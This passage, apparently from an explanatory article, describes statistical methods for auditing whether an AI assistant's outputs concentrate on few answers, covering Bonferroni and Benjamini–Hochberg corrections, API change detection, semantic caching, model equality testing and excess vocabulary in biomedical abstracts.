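Testing 30 cities also creates false alarms. If the assistant chose evenly everywhere, there would still be a 79% chance that at least one city failed at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 30, so a city fails only if its p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme under even choice) is below 0.00167. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Wang and colleagues applied to 63 comparisons, is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × 0.05/30. It then finds the last one below its limit and flags that city and all those ranked before it. Suppose these are the five smallest p-values:

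| City | Matching pairs | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 622 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0017 |
| B | 330 | 0.00007 | 0.0033 |
| C | 303 | 0.0023 | 0.0050 |
| D | 296 | 0.0053 | 0.0067 |
| E | 280 | 0.031 | 0.0083 |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag all five cities. Bonferroni, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, flags A and B. Benjamini–Hochberg flags A to D. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cities, which suits an audit that will follow up on every flag.

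A city can fail the test even when its recommendations are only slightly concentrated. In city C, recommendations match about as often as they would if the assistant chose evenly among 16 companies instead of 20, a difference few customers would notice.

These tests also assume the recommendations are independent. The auditor can check this by comparing how often recommendations match in the 950 pairs from the same account and in the 4,000 pairs from different accounts. If matches are much more common within accounts, the assistant is probably treating the accounts differently, and each account needs its own analysis.

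### Baselines and updates

The even split is a fair reference only if the companies are equally suitable. If they aren't, the auditor can compare the assistant with people instead. For a fair comparison, the auditor should give people the same request and options, collect the same number of answers and sort them by the same rules.

When comparing two systems, the auditor also needs to know how much each one varies by itself. Pu and colleagues measured the overlap between the web pages that GPT-5.4 cited in pairs of replies, meaning the pages both replies cited as a share of all the pages either cited. Two replies to the same question through the same route, either ChatGPT or the API, overlapped by only 17–18%. Between ChatGPT and the API, the overlap was 10.9%. The route does make a difference, but most of the variation would be there anyway.

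The difference between the API and the chat page can change over time, so an auditor can't rely on measuring it once. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies had denser formatting than the API's with GPT-5.3 but sparser formatting with GPT-5.4. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* warns that many updates happen silently, so a model can change even while its name stays the same.

Repeating a full audit every day would be expensive, but cheaper tests can show when a new one is due. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly request a single token and track the average log-probability of each candidate. They report that this can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only where the API reveals token probabilities. For other APIs, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*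 (2026) searches for prompts whose outputs shift sharply after even a tiny change to the model, then samples those prompts regularly. Neither method shows whether the outputs became more or less varied, so a detected change is a reason to repeat the audit.

### Obstacles for outsiders

According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), users typically get only limited information about a model's output probabilities, such as those of the five likeliest tokens. Without the full probabilities, an auditor has to count outputs, and rare outcomes take many requests to find. An auditor needs about 300 requests for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that has a probability of 1%.

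If the provider doesn't let the auditor change the temperature, the auditor can still measure what users receive, but may be unable to tell how much of the concentration comes from the model and how much from the decoder. The distinction matters mainly to someone who wants to reduce the concentration.

Some services also use semantic caching, where a new request may get a stored reply to an earlier request with much the same meaning. A hundred requests could then all get the same reply, even if the model would have given varied answers. Users would still see the repetition, but changing the model wouldn't fix it. Long replies that match word for word are a warning sign of caching, and an auditor can investigate by rewording the request and spreading the sessions over several days.

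Routing can have the opposite effect. If accounts reach different versions, and each version tends to give a different answer, the pooled results look more varied than what any one user sees. Personalisation can do the same, which is another reason to analyse accounts separately.

A provider might also recognise the audit. The rank-based paper warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed queries and send them to a better model. An audit of concentration is especially easy to spot because it repeats the same request. Spreading the requests across accounts and days helps, but an outsider can't rule out detection.

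### Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

An auditor can compare two sets of outputs without sorting them into outcomes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for whether an API's outputs come from the same distribution as a reference set, which could come from the original version of an open-weight model or from the same API at an earlier date.

The test uses a similarity score for pairs of replies to the same prompt. If P is the reference and Q is the API, the distance between them is

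average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

If identical outputs score 1 and all others score 0, the first two terms are the collision probabilities, and the distance equals Σ (p − q)². If one system always answers heads and the other always answers tails, the distance is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Longer texts match exactly too rarely for this score to be useful, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two texts had the same token or character.

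To check whether the distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the outputs between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the distributions probably differ. In simulations with an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing a model's weights or adding a hidden watermark to its text.

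Gao and colleagues then tested 31 versions of Meta's Llama models from nine API providers in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights. At the time, only two providers disclosed changes that could alter the outputs. Fireworks AI disclosed semantic caching and Together.ai disclosed compressed weights. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper states that he did the work in his role at Stanford and that nobody shared the results with any provider before publication.)

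The first two terms of the distance can help show which set is more varied, which the distance alone doesn't. If the average similarity within Q is higher than within P, the API's replies are more alike. Gao and colleagues suspected this of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B. In the three continuations they printed of a passage about a book on horror films, it gave the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988 every time. Of the original model's three continuations, two gave different publishers and years, and the third gave neither. Three examples are too few to show that the API was generally more repetitive, but a larger sample could.

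Testers who can run an open-weight model themselves can also use a rank-based test. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the tester takes one reply from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local model's probabilities to rank them. If the API serves the same model, its reply should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The test needs only one API reply per prompt, but it doesn't work for closed models such as Claude.

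### Traces in published text

People without access to a system can still look for its recurring patterns in what others publish. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to estimate how many 2024 abstracts would have contained it without chatbots, then compared this estimate with the actual number.

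"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" had a smaller relative increase but appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. If the forecast is right and the extra uses come from language models, at least 5.2% of abstracts must have gone through one. To improve this lower bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%. Their final lower bound was 13.5% overall and above 40% in some groups of papers.

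The method needs no examples of known machine-written text. But it can't separate the influence of different models, identify which abstracts a model helped write, or distinguish authors who used a model from those who picked up the words themselves. The result depends on both how many authors use models and how often those models favour the words. It is good evidence that a shared style has reached published writing, but it doesn't measure any model's output distribution or show that the papers contain fewer ideas.

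### What developers could publish

Developers could do much of this more easily than outsiders because they know which version answered each request and can see its token probabilities. If they don't monitor repetition, that would be what Bajaj calls incidental blindness, which a developer can fix by adding a known measurement.

Pu and colleagues report that the chat settings aren't documented well enough for independent evaluation. They want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to give researchers large-scale access to the system that consumers use. They tested the systems' outputs rather than reviewing the developers' own reports, so their study doesn't show whether any developer already publishes a measure of output distributions.

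To check whether a system's outputs concentrate on a few answers, a reader can look in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. Per-output metrics such as accuracy don't measure this. A useful entry would name the request and the product, state how many fresh sessions the developer ran and how it sorted the replies, and give the count for each outcome. Anyone could then calculate the top share, effective number and collision probability from the counts and compare them with their own reference.
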